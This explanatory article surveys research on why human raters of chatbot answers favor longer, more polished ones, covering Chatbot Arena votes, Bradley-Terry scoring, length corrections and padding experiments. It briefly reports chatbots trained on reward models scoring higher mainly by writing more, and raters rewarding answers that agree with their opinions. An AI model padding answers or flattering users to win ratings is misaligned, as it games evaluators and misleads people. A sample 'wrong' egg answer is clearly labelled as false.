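# Human rater preferences for longer and more polished chatbot answers

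## How people are asked to compare chatbot answers

Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so developers and researchers compare two chatbots by having people read a question and an answer from each, then pick the better answer. These raters tend to choose the longer and better-written answer, and they often miss its errors. Some of this preference may be harmless, since an answer with more information usually needs more words. Some may come from length and good writing alone, and much of the research on the subject tries to tell the two apart.

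Developers and researchers use these choices to rank chatbots on public leaderboards and to train them. For training, a developer fits a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would choose, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. If the people choosing prefer long answers, the chatbot can learn to write longer ones.

Suppose someone asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, and four chatbots answer:

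| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Short | About a week, peeled or unpeeled. |
| Padded | Great question! Hard-boiled eggs are a handy snack, and it makes sense to wonder how long they last. In the fridge, hard-boiled eggs will keep for about a week, whether peeled or unpeeled. So, to sum up, you have about a week to enjoy them. |
| Fuller | About a week, peeled or unpeeled. Put them in the fridge within two hours of cooking, because bacteria grow quickly at room temperature. Leave the shells on until you need the eggs, since peeled ones dry out, and write the cooking date on the box. |
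| Wrong | Hard-boiled eggs keep for about three weeks in the fridge. Boiling kills the bacteria inside, and the intact shell then works as a natural seal that keeps the egg fresh. Once you peel an egg, eat it within a day or two for best flavor. |

The correct figure is a week. Raw eggs in the shell keep for three weeks or more, which makes the wrong answer plausible, but boiling removes the shell's protective coating. The short answer has six words and each of the others has 45.

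### Comparing and rating

A rater is anyone, paid or unpaid, who judges answers. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. The best-known site for this is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023. A visitor types in any question, two anonymous models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they use this format because it is hard to hold so many different visitors to one grading standard, and picking the better of two answers is easier for them than scoring each one.

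Other versions of the task also ask how much better the winner is. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training chatbots with human feedback, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used in its early work on its chatbot Claude. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one answer. According to Lambert, almost all developers discard the extra detail and train only on which answer won. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic study that used the eight-point scale, dropped every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest preference and counted all the rest equally.

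Raters can also rank several answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) showed raters four to nine answers at a time. This makes collecting comparisons much faster, because ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs.

On a rating scale, by contrast, the rater judges one answer on its own. Ouyang and colleagues asked for an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and a set of yes-or-no checks, including whether the answer made something up. A rater who knew enough about eggs to spot the error could give the wrong egg answer a 6 for quality and still fail it on that check. Scores also show whether either answer was any good, which a plain choice between two answers does not.

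Scores depend on people's standards, which differ from person to person and change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this change on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers but can also vote "both are bad", which is in effect a score. They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. This is a good reason to use comparisons rather than scores, at least when the data span more than a few months.

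Raters don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a small group, but a single vote is clearly weak evidence, so findings about raters have to rest on many votes.

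### Who the raters are

Much of the early training data came from crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay and usually have no training in the subject they judge. Bai and colleagues recruited theirs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and on Upwork. Roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data at one stage. The researchers vetted them by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The researchers told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work.

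Contractors get more supervision. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, chose them with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Any two of these contractors agreed about 73% of the time. They were mostly judging answers to other people's questions, so they had to guess what the person asking had wanted. Their instructions prioritized helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same contractor could therefore be more forgiving of a chatty wrong answer when producing training data than in the final evaluation.

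Visitors to public voting sites bring their own questions, and nobody pays or trains them. Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and about a year later the vote count was over 3 million, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, a narrower group than its size might lead readers to assume. The French government runs a similar site, described in *compar:IA* (2026). The paper cautions that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting, though it did not measure this.

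Some raters are domain experts, with professional training in the subject of the question. In the public dataset MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each of the 10,461 answer pairs, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). *Hybrid preferences*, from the Allen Institute for AI, which built the dataset, reports that the raters were recruited through the platform Prolific. Studies use the word "expert" loosely, though. The experts who rechecked Arena votes for Chiang and colleagues were Berkeley graduate students, who were told to look things up and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They may have differed from the average voter more in the time they took and their use of a search engine than in any special knowledge.

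### From votes to scores

A leaderboard needs one number per chatbot, and the votes come as wins and losses between pairs. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength score *s* and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

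With equal scores the chance is one half. As the gap grows it approaches certainty.

Suppose that the four egg answers are typical of the chatbots that wrote them, and that raters compare these chatbots on many everyday questions. The fuller chatbot beats the padded one in 75 of 100 comparisons, or odds of 3 to 1. The gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 1.1. The padded chatbot beats the short one in 60 of 100, or odds of 1.5 to 1, so that gap is about 0.4. Since only gaps matter, the short chatbot can have a score of 0, which puts the padded one at 0.4 and the fuller one at 1.5. The model also predicts that the fuller chatbot would beat the short one about 82% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. With dozens of chatbots, no set of scores matches every result exactly, so a computer looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.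 Many tables then convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, the gap between the fuller and the padded chatbot is about 190 points.

In this example, the padded chatbot ranks above the short one although its answers contain no more information. The formula doesn't account for why people voted as they did, so the score combines the effects of accuracy, length and cheerful openings. *Does style matter?*, by LMSYS, the research group that ran the Arena, illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One gives correct but terse answers, while the other is weaker on substance and writes long, flowery, well-formatted ones. Votes alone place both on a single scale, so LMSYS later added separate terms for length and formatting.

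### Length, verbosity and polish

Length is the number of words or tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes and generates. Verbosity means words beyond what the question needs. The padded and the fuller egg answers are equally long, but nearly all of the verbosity is in the padded one. Polish is surface quality, meaning grammar, smooth wording, a confident tone and tidy presentation. The wrong answer is highly polished, and a six-word answer can be polished too.

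A length preference is a tendency for raters to choose the longer of two answers more often than not, for whatever reason. Length bias is the part of that preference that remains when content and correctness are equal. Published work often uses these terms more loosely. *Skewed Score* (2025), which offers a statistical method for checking human and automatic graders, uses "length bias" for a grader's sensitivity to the difference in token count. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that winning medical answers are systematically longer than losing ones and takes this to indicate a "verbosity bias", though the longer answers may simply have been better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) is more careful, warning that the effect it estimated need not be length bias because length and quality tend to go together. It gives this warning even though it had returning raters judge 300 comparisons in which the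 weaker text had been rewritten to reverse which text was longer. Quality here is a confounder, a third factor that affects both an answer's length and its rating and so distorts the link between them.

Separate evidence is needed for three claims that are easy to confuse: that longer answers win more often, that their length makes them win, and that raters miss errors. Votes and word counts are enough to check whether longer answers win more often. To show that length is the cause, a researcher has to vary it while keeping everything else the same, or correct for everything else that differs. Showing that raters miss errors requires knowing where the errors are.

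The Berkeley students' recheck is relevant only to missed errors. The students agreed with the Arena's voters on 73% to 83% of pairs and with each other on 79% or 90%, depending on which models were competing. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. In one of the two match-ups, though, the voters agreed with one of the students more often than the two students agreed with each other. The agreement rates also don't distinguish between errors overlooked in long answers and those overlooked in short ones.

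### What each choice about the eggs would show

The short answer and the padded one give the same fact, so if most raters pick the padded one, length bias is the obvious explanation, though not the only one. The padding adds a greeting and full sentences as well as extra words, and some raters may just like the warmer tone. Others may find the smooth prose easier to understand, or feel that more work went into it. A strict test of length would need padding as dry in tone as the short answer.

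When a rater picks the fuller answer over the short one, the vote adds to the measured preference for length. It is not evidence of bias, because the fuller answer includes useful advice about refrigerating the eggs within two hours. A vote for the short answer does not mean the rater is unbiased either, since that rater may only have wanted the number.

If a rater picks the wrong 45-word answer over the short one, the error did not prevent that choice. The two answers contradict each other, so an attentive rater knows that at least one is wrong, and may have noticed the conflict and guessed badly. The rater might have been just as likely to pick the wrong answer if it had said only "About three weeks", so raters would need to be shown that version to test whether length affected the choice.

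The padded and fuller answers are the same length, so length can't decide between them. A clear preference for the fuller one would show that raters respond to content or to a more direct style, but they could still have a length bias that affects their choices only when lengths differ. The padded and wrong answers are also the same length, but only the wrong one gives reasons. Raters who choose it may do so because the explanation sounds informed, while those who choose the padded answer may know about eggs or may simply like praise such as "Great question!"

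Of these pairs, the fuller answer against the wrong one best tests whether raters miss errors, because both answers are equally long, similarly polished and full of practical advice. A rater who picks the wrong answer has very probably missed the error, but a rater who picks the fuller one may have missed it too, since raters who notice no error still have to choose and will sometimes pick the correct answer. If those raters split evenly and everyone who spots the error votes against it, a wrong answer that got 30% of the votes would mean that about 60% of raters had missed the error.

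## How often the longer answer wins in public comparison data

The simplest way to measure a length preference is to take many pairwise comparisons, exclude ties and pairs of equal length, and calculate how often raters chose the longer answer. If length were unrelated to their choices, they would choose the longer answer about 50% of the time.

Only three of the six possible pairs of egg answers differ in length, because the padded, fuller and wrong answers all have 45 words. Each of these pairs compares one of those answers with the short one. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the padded answer to the short one, 82% prefer the fuller one and 40% prefer the wrong one. The longer answer then wins 61% of the comparisons. That figure averages the effects of padding, useful advice and a factual error, and a reader can't work out the separate results from it alone.

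Large public datasets have the same problem. Publications about them also tend to report other measures, such as average lengths or the weights in a statistical model, instead of how often the longer answer wins, which makes the datasets hard to compare.

### Five datasets

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) measured the length of the texts that crowdworkers preferred and rejected in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied the role of length in chatbot training using the WebGPT comparisons, which contain people's choices between long answers to open-ended questions. In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), native speakers compared chatbot answers in ten Indian languages. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human choices between long answers, most of them from Reddit and Stack Exchange.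 LMSYS published its own analysis of length for Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Raters | Task | Result on length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons, 2021 (19,600 pairs) | Human raters | Long answers to open-ended questions | A reward model trained on the choices gave longer answers higher scores | *A Long Way to Go* |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless, 2022 (169,350 pairs) | Crowdworkers | Replies in a conversation | Preferred texts were 2.87 words longer on average | Oprea and Bâra |
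| Chatbot Arena, analysis of August 2024 | Site visitors | Visitors' own questions | Length had a larger effect than lists, headers or bold type | LMSYS |
| PARIKSHA, 2024 (21,690 pairs) | Three native speakers per pair | Questions on health, finance and local culture | Slight preference for longer answers, weaker once the gap passed 100 words | Watts and colleagues |
| LFQA-HP-1M, 2026 (1.3 million pairs) | Mostly Reddit and Stack Exchange users | Questions that need an explanation | More complete answers won more often; word count was not among the qualities tested | Jahan and colleagues |

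In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. These figures seem to cover whole conversations rather than only the final replies. The two texts in a pair are identical up to the last reply, so the 16-character gap in the averages comes from the final replies and would be a larger percentage of their length alone.

A small average difference in length is compatible with either a weak or a fairly strong preference for longer answers. If the two texts always differed by ten words, an average of 2.87 extra words would mean that raters chose the longer one in 64% of pairs, but if they always differed by 50 words, it would mean 53%. Oprea and Bâra report that most pairs are close in length and a few are far apart, and they found only a weak link between a text's length and its chance of winning. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues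 (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, plotted the crowdworkers' choices against the difference in word count and also concluded that people tended to favor the longer answer. They then had two language models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, judge conversations from the same dataset. The models were less likely than people to prefer the shorter answer, and often chose the longer one when people had chosen the shorter.

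The evidence from WebGPT is less direct. *A Long Way to Go* found that the scores of a reward model trained on these comparisons rose strongly with length, and that chatbots trained to earn high scores did so mainly by writing more. People probably did tend to choose longer answers, but training can exaggerate a weak tendency, so we can't use this result to estimate how often they chose the longer one.

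Watts and colleagues come closest to reporting how often the longer answer wins. They put 20 questions in each language to between 12 and 20 chatbots. Three raters compared each pair of answers on a smartphone and recorded a spoken reason, and the majority decided the result. The raters slightly favored the longer answer, and the preference grew with the gap in length. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs, it chose the longer answer about 60% of the time for gaps of 40 to 100 words. People favored longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did.

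The preference weakened beyond 100 words. The study limited answers to 300 words, and Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest contained gibberish, because many of the models wrote poorly in these languages. If they are right, raters noticed worthless text when it was obvious enough. Differences between the chatbots may explain some of the preference for longer answers. Strong models such as GPT-4o competed with small ones that had little training in Indian languages, and if the strong models also wrote more, longer answers would have won partly because they were better.

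The largest dataset should be interpreted with the most caution. For Reddit and Stack Exchange, it infers preferences from comment scores rather than side-by-side choices. It treats one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still scored higher. This rule is sensible because the earlier comment had more time to gather votes, but it makes the later comment the winner in every pair. Long comments take longer to write, so they may tend to appear later. If so, the winners would be longer on average even if voters ignored length.

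Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, found that the preferred answers in 14 widely used preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones. They attribute this to the human raters. However, many preference datasets contain no direct human comparisons. Of the three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*, only WebGPT has them. Another infers preferences from upvotes, and the third uses synthetic preferences, made without human judges. Finding the same pattern in many preference datasets is therefore weaker evidence about people than finding it in as many sets of direct human comparisons.

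Shorter answers won often, though none of these studies reports that they won most of the time. If the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, for example, the shorter one wins the other 40%. In the test sample of Jahan and colleagues, people preferred the shorter answer and GPT-4o picked the longer one in 248 pairs, while people preferred the longer answer and GPT-4o picked the shorter one in 171.

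### Correcting the Arena votes for length

The longer answer's raw win rate can be above 50% because people like longer answers or because better chatbots happen to write more. In August 2024, LMSYS tried to separate these two effects by adding answer length to the Bradley-Terry model.

It first had to decide how to measure a difference in length. Twenty extra tokens are hardly noticeable in an answer of 500, but they double an answer of 20. LMSYS therefore divided the difference by the combined length of both answers:

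$$d = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens this gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens it gives 20/60, or about 0.33. LMSYS then normalized these values, which means putting them on a common scale, and added them to the model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here *s* is a chatbot's strength as before, *z* is the normalized length difference and γ is a coefficient for the effect of length. A computer estimates the strengths and the coefficient together from the votes. This works because the same chatbot writes long answers to some questions and short answers to others. If each chatbot's answers never varied in length, the votes would give almost no way to distinguish a strong chatbot from a merely wordy one.

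LMSYS treated three kinds of formatting in the same way, counting the lists, headers and pieces of bold text in each answer. It ran the analysis with all four factors, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Factors in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

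Length has by far the largest coefficient. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the model includes length, so most of the apparent appeal of lists arises because answers with lists tend to be longer. Controlling for formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length.

The size of the 0.249 effect depends on how large one unit is. LMSYS does not define "normalize", but the usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. One unit would then be one standard deviation of the length difference. Between two equally strong chatbots, an answer one unit longer has odds of winning of e<sup>0.249</sup>, or 1.28 to 1. That is a 56% chance, equivalent to an advantage of about 43 Elo points. An answer two units longer wins about 62% of the time. One unit of any one kind of formatting raises the chance to less than 51%.

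The post doesn't give the standard deviation either. If it were 0.33, an answer with twice as many tokens as its rival would be one unit longer. Most pairs differ by less than one unit, so the longer answer's average win rate is below 56%. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the longer answer should win about 55% of the votes between equally strong chatbots. This modest effect applies to the chatbots and visitors of mid-2024.

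The correction nevertheless moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. These changes in rank exaggerate the changes in score, because five chatbots had shared 6th place and even a small change in score could separate them. The size of a coefficient also doesn't determine how much a particular chatbot gains or loses. Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up only two places, to 14th, but correcting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Its plain formatting seems to have lost it more votes than its brevity did, although the correction for formatting also corrects for some of the effect of length.

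Before the correction, the padded egg chatbot scored about 0.4 higher than the short one. If its answers are typically 1.6 units longer, length accounts for 1.6 × 0.249, or about 0.4, and the corrected scores are equal. This looks fair, since the padding added no information.

### Taking account of more than length and formatting

The Arena analysis does not measure what the answers say. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They selected just over 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a single question and a clear winner, and described the answers by 29 properties. The language model GPT-4-Turbo rated most of these, including clarity, friendliness, amount of information and number of errors, while a program counted the words. Four of the researchers checked a sample of the ratings and agreed with 93% of those for basic properties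 and 85% of the errors the model had reported.

For every pair, Li and colleagues recorded which answer had more of each property, but not by how much. They then ran a regression to estimate how strongly each property was linked to winning when the others were equal. They report the result as the percentage of the time an answer wins when it has more of one property than its rival and ties on all the rest. A property with no effect gets 50%.

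The appeal of length varied with the type of question. In casual conversation and questions about values, people favored length more than any of the other 28 properties studied. It was also among the top three for requests for advice and for questions of knowledge, where the absence of severe errors ranked above it. Length did not make the top three for creative writing and everyday tasks, where people cared more about originality, adherence to the stated requirements and severe errors. A dataset's overall length preference must therefore depend partly on what people ask. Visitors who mostly want to chat would produce a higher figure than visitors who mostly want poems, even if they all judged the same way.

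Since the regression includes information, relevance and errors, any remaining preference for length is closer to length bias than anything in the Arena analysis, but it still isn't a clean measure. GPT-4-Turbo rated information on a scale from 0 to 3, so two answers with the same rating could contain quite different amounts. If the short and the fuller egg answers both got a 2, and people chose the fuller one for its advice about refrigeration, the regression would attribute their preference to length. Because the content ratings are less precise than the word counts, length tends to look more important than it is. Most question types also had only about 400 pairs, so the exact order of the 29 properties is uncertain.

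In the same regression, an answer with fewer severe errors than its rival, and otherwise equal to it, won 63% of the time. Having fewer moderate errors gave a win rate of 52% and fewer minor errors 49%, so neither made much difference. When GPT-4-Turbo chose the winners, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 76% chance of winning. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo is. That is probably true, but GPT-4-Turbo had also decided what counted as an error, so its choices were bound to fit its own list better than people's choices did. The votes also don't distinguish visitors who missed an error from those who noticed it and didn't mind.

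Visitors clearly disliked answers that admitted a limitation, such as by declining a request or saying the chatbot could not help. They also favored answers that agreed with the opinions in their questions.

Li and colleagues then tested whether chatbots could use these preferences to win more comparisons. They instructed four chatbots to write answers with people's three favorite properties for the type of question, or with the three least liked. Two of the researchers compared the results with ordinary GPT-4-Turbo answers on 80 questions. The favorite properties raised win rates by at most 3.75 percentage points, or three questions out of 80. The least liked properties lowered win rates by more, especially for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose win rate fell from 24% to 4%. The instructions changed several properties at once and included length only for some types of question, so the results don't isolate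 the effect of length.

Jahan and colleagues ran a similar regression on about 5,000 of their pairs, using nine qualities as predictors. It predicted people's choices correctly 68% of the time, almost as well as GPT-4o did. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59. Completeness, which usually requires a longer answer, was second at 0.41.

Conciseness also had a positive weight, 0.17. The study measured it by lexical density, roughly the share of words that carry content rather than grammar. A long answer can score as well as a short one, so the weight doesn't show that people like short answers. The fuller egg answer would do well on both completeness and conciseness, while the greeting and summary in the padded answer would count against it. These results are consistent with raters wanting thorough answers without filler, but the weights are too small and too dependent on rough automatic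 scores to prove it.

Relevance had a weight of –0.31, as if people preferred answers that strayed from the question. Jahan and colleagues suggest that very detailed answers may score high on relevance and still lose, but overlap between the scores is a more likely explanation. A language model rated relevance, coherence and completeness with similar instructions, and an answer that does well on one will usually do well on the others. A regression can then misjudge their separate effects and give one of them a negative weight. Length overlaps with many good qualities too, so its weight in any regression depends on which of those qualities the researchers included and how well they measured them.

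### What the votes leave open

LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality in ways the model does not capture. It gives the example of a question that requires reasoning, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and also more likely to be right. The model includes each chatbot's strength, but only as an average over all questions. On a particular question, the longer answer may be better, and the regression then counts its success as an effect of length.

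This also affects the corrected rankings. The fuller egg chatbot's answers are as long as the padded one's, so it loses the same 0.4 points for length, and its lead over the short chatbot shrinks from 1.5 to 1.1. The correction removes credit for the padded chatbot's cheerful greeting, but also for the fuller chatbot's food safety advice. A corrected ranking can show how much length could matter, but it doesn't rank chatbots by the substance of their answers.

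Hu and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. In their tests, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. But GPT-4 judged the answers, so the tests show little about human raters.

Pooled votes also hide differences between raters. The longer answer might win 55% of the time because every rater slightly prefers length, or because one rater in ten always chooses the longer answer and the other nine ignore length. In the second case, finding and excluding a few careless raters would be enough to reduce the preference. Li and colleagues and LMSYS both treated all visitors as one group, so their figures fit either explanation.

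The votes also don't include raters' reasons. Looking through examples, Watts and colleagues found that their raters tended to prefer friendly answers with good formatting, everyday language and examples. Friendly phrases and examples both add words, so people who like them will choose longer answers even if they don't care about length. An answer can also win without being accurate. When human raters had marked both answers in a pair as containing made-up content, people still picked a winner 53% of the time.

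More votes of the same kind would make these percentages more precise but wouldn't separate the effect of length from that of the qualities that come with it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials, in which chance decides how long an answer is.

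## Whether length itself causes the preference

Votes alone can't separate the effect of length from that of content. An experiment could, by asking raters to choose between answers that give the same facts equally accurately at different lengths. Raters biased toward longer answers would choose the longer one more than half the time, and those biased toward shorter answers less than half.

Such pairs are hard to write. The short egg answer, "About a week, peeled or unpeeled", could become "Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week in the fridge, and this applies to eggs that you have peeled as well as to eggs that you have not." The new version has 28 words instead of six, adds no advice and avoids the padded answer's cheerful tone, but it is clumsy. A rater who rejects it may dislike the clumsiness rather than the length. Adding words always changes the style too, so an experiment can only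 measure the effect of one particular way of lengthening answers.

Confounders can also make length look worse than it is. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students understood less, and were more often confused again, after longer replies from an AI tutor. The students who got long replies may have been struggling more to begin with. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding, even after the analysis controlled for length.

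### People judging padded answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came close to the ideal experiment with human raters. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. They then told it to make each answer longer without changing anything else, and afterwards to shorten the long version. Raters compared the long version with the shortened one and never saw the original.

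A language model told to lengthen an answer may also smooth the wording or shift the tone, so comparing the result with the original would mix these side effects with the effect of length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed having the model shorten the lengthened answer again and comparing the two rewrites. Both then show the side effects, which should roughly cancel out. They may not cancel completely, since the short text has gone through one more rewrite than the long one.

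Three raters from Prolific judged each pair of answers, and the majority choice counted as the result. Raters could call a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. The majority chose the longer answer 33.7% of the time, while four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average for the same pairs.

The human result covers 89 of the 100 pairs, because the other 11 ended in ties or three-way splits. The longer answer won 30 of the 89. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, but its share is still clearly below half. Even if the longer answer had won the other 11 pairs, its total would have been 41 out of 100.

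Individual raters had weaker preferences than this suggests. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three raters agreed on just 14 of the 89 pairs. If they had picked between the two answers at random, they would have agreed on about 22. In the other 75 pairs, two raters outvoted the third. If the third always chose the other answer rather than a tie, between 39% and 50% of individual votes went to the longer answer. The average rater therefore had at most a mild preference for the shorter answer, which majority voting turned into a two-to-one result.

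The two versions also differed in more than length. In the paper's sample pair, the short answer says in ten words that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one, at 41 words, recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions the hormone cortisol, and calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". Raters would be expected to like the added facts but not the stilted wording. When the researchers tested jargon separately, the more technical version of an answer won only 20.9% of the time, so raters may have been rejecting the wording rather than the length.

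The jargon test also shows why experiments are needed. In a sample of existing preference data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. But answers with technical terms may well tend to be better informed, so raters could appear to prefer jargon until an experiment varies it on its own.

These raters probably read more carefully than most visitors to Chatbot Arena. The researchers asked them to pay close attention and warned that they would not accept careless work. The questions were also short, and many short questions don't need long answers. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that attentive people don't reward padding on simple questions, but much weaker evidence about people who vote quickly or ask harder questions.

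### Cutting answers as well as padding them

If a rater rejects padding, that could mean that the rater cares about content or just likes short texts. A second test can distinguish these explanations by removing content from a complete answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used both tests. In 50 expansion pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but had no new facts. In 25 truncation pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The pattern across both tests shows what a judge cares about:

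| What the judge cares about | Original against padded version | Complete against cut version |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Padded | Complete |
| Brevity only | Original | Cut |
| Content only | Tie | Complete |
| Neither | No preference | No preference |

A judge who prefers a longer, more complete answer could be responding to either its information or its length. If the same judge showed no preference between an answer and a padded version of it, that would be the best evidence that content matters and length does not.

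Soumik gave these tests only to language models. The study's two human raters judged 30 pairs that differed in formatting, and they preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters chose the more structured version of an answer much more often, at about the same rate as the reward models (89.5%). Soumik's human sample is too small to establish the size of the effect, and the two studies changed the formatting in different ways.

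People have therefore taken a version of the padding test, but neither study gave them the truncation test. Giving both tests to the same raters would be useful, because raters who reject padding may also accept an answer that leaves out something important.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Researchers can also compare answers of about the same length, without rewriting them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) did this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, a later version of their paper on 14 preference datasets. Their 25 human judges, who work in technology and know language models well, compared answers to 805 questions with reference answers by GPT-4. One round used the standard reference answers, which average 364 words. In the other, each reference answer was in the same 200-word range as the answer it was compared with, such as 0–200 or 200–400 words.

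| Answers by | Instruction | Wins against standard reference | Wins against reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 | Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Concise | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Detailed | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Concise | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Detailed | 45.5% | 40.0% |

For GPT-4, matching the lengths brought both results about halfway to an even split. This shift combines the effects of length and content, because the shorter references also contained less information. A concise answer is missing fewer details when compared with a 150-word reference than with a 364-word one.

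The other two models' results are harder to explain by length. Their concise answers lost about as heavily to references of similar length as to the standard ones, and Qwen's did slightly worse against those of similar length. Judges must have had other reasons for rejecting these answers, probably that GPT-4's were better. Even in the similar-length comparisons, a 40-word answer could be compared with a 190-word one, which may partly explain why GPT-4's concise answers won only 29.6% of comparisons with other GPT-4 answers.

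*JudgmentBench* takes another approach by reversing which text is longer. In its original pairs, the better text was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. If the human raters had simply chosen the longer text, they would have picked the better one almost every time. They picked the better text in only 66.9% of comparisons, though length may still have affected their choices.

Twelve of the raters also judged the reversed pairs. Suppose they chose the better text 70% of the time when it was longer and 60% when it was shorter. A simple calculation would take the midpoint, 65%, as the rate if length had no effect, and conclude that length shifts the rate by five points in either direction. This assumes that the reversal changes only length. But a weak text that gets longer may also gain useful detail, in which case the five points would include some of the effect of better content.

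Researchers who can't rewrite the answers can also use regression. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimates how much of one answer's meaning is missing from the other and includes this estimate in a regression alongside length. The two measures overlapped little enough for the regression to estimate their effects separately, which helps because longer answers tend to contain more information. But new content isn't always good. Both the fuller egg answer and the wrong one would contain plenty that the short answer lacks.

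### Why the effect has no single size

Some questions call for longer answers than others. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast requests to explain something "like I'm five", where people tend to want detail, with specific questions such as what makes garlic spicy. They sorted their main dataset into two such groups by comparing the lengths of winning and losing answers, so the sorting can't confirm that the preferred length depends on the question. Their evidence from Reddit is more useful. The link between people's ratings and answer length varied among communities for academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. This is only a correlation, and a community may prefer long answers because its questions need them.

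Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some ask for one fact, such as the capital of Australia, and some ask for a single line of code. Others, like the one-word message "help", are too vague to answer and need only a short question in return. For each prompt, they wrote a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. They used these answers to measure how much longer than necessary chatbots' replies were, but the answers would also work well in a test of human raters. If raters preferred longer replies to these prompts, it would be hard to argue that they needed the extra information.

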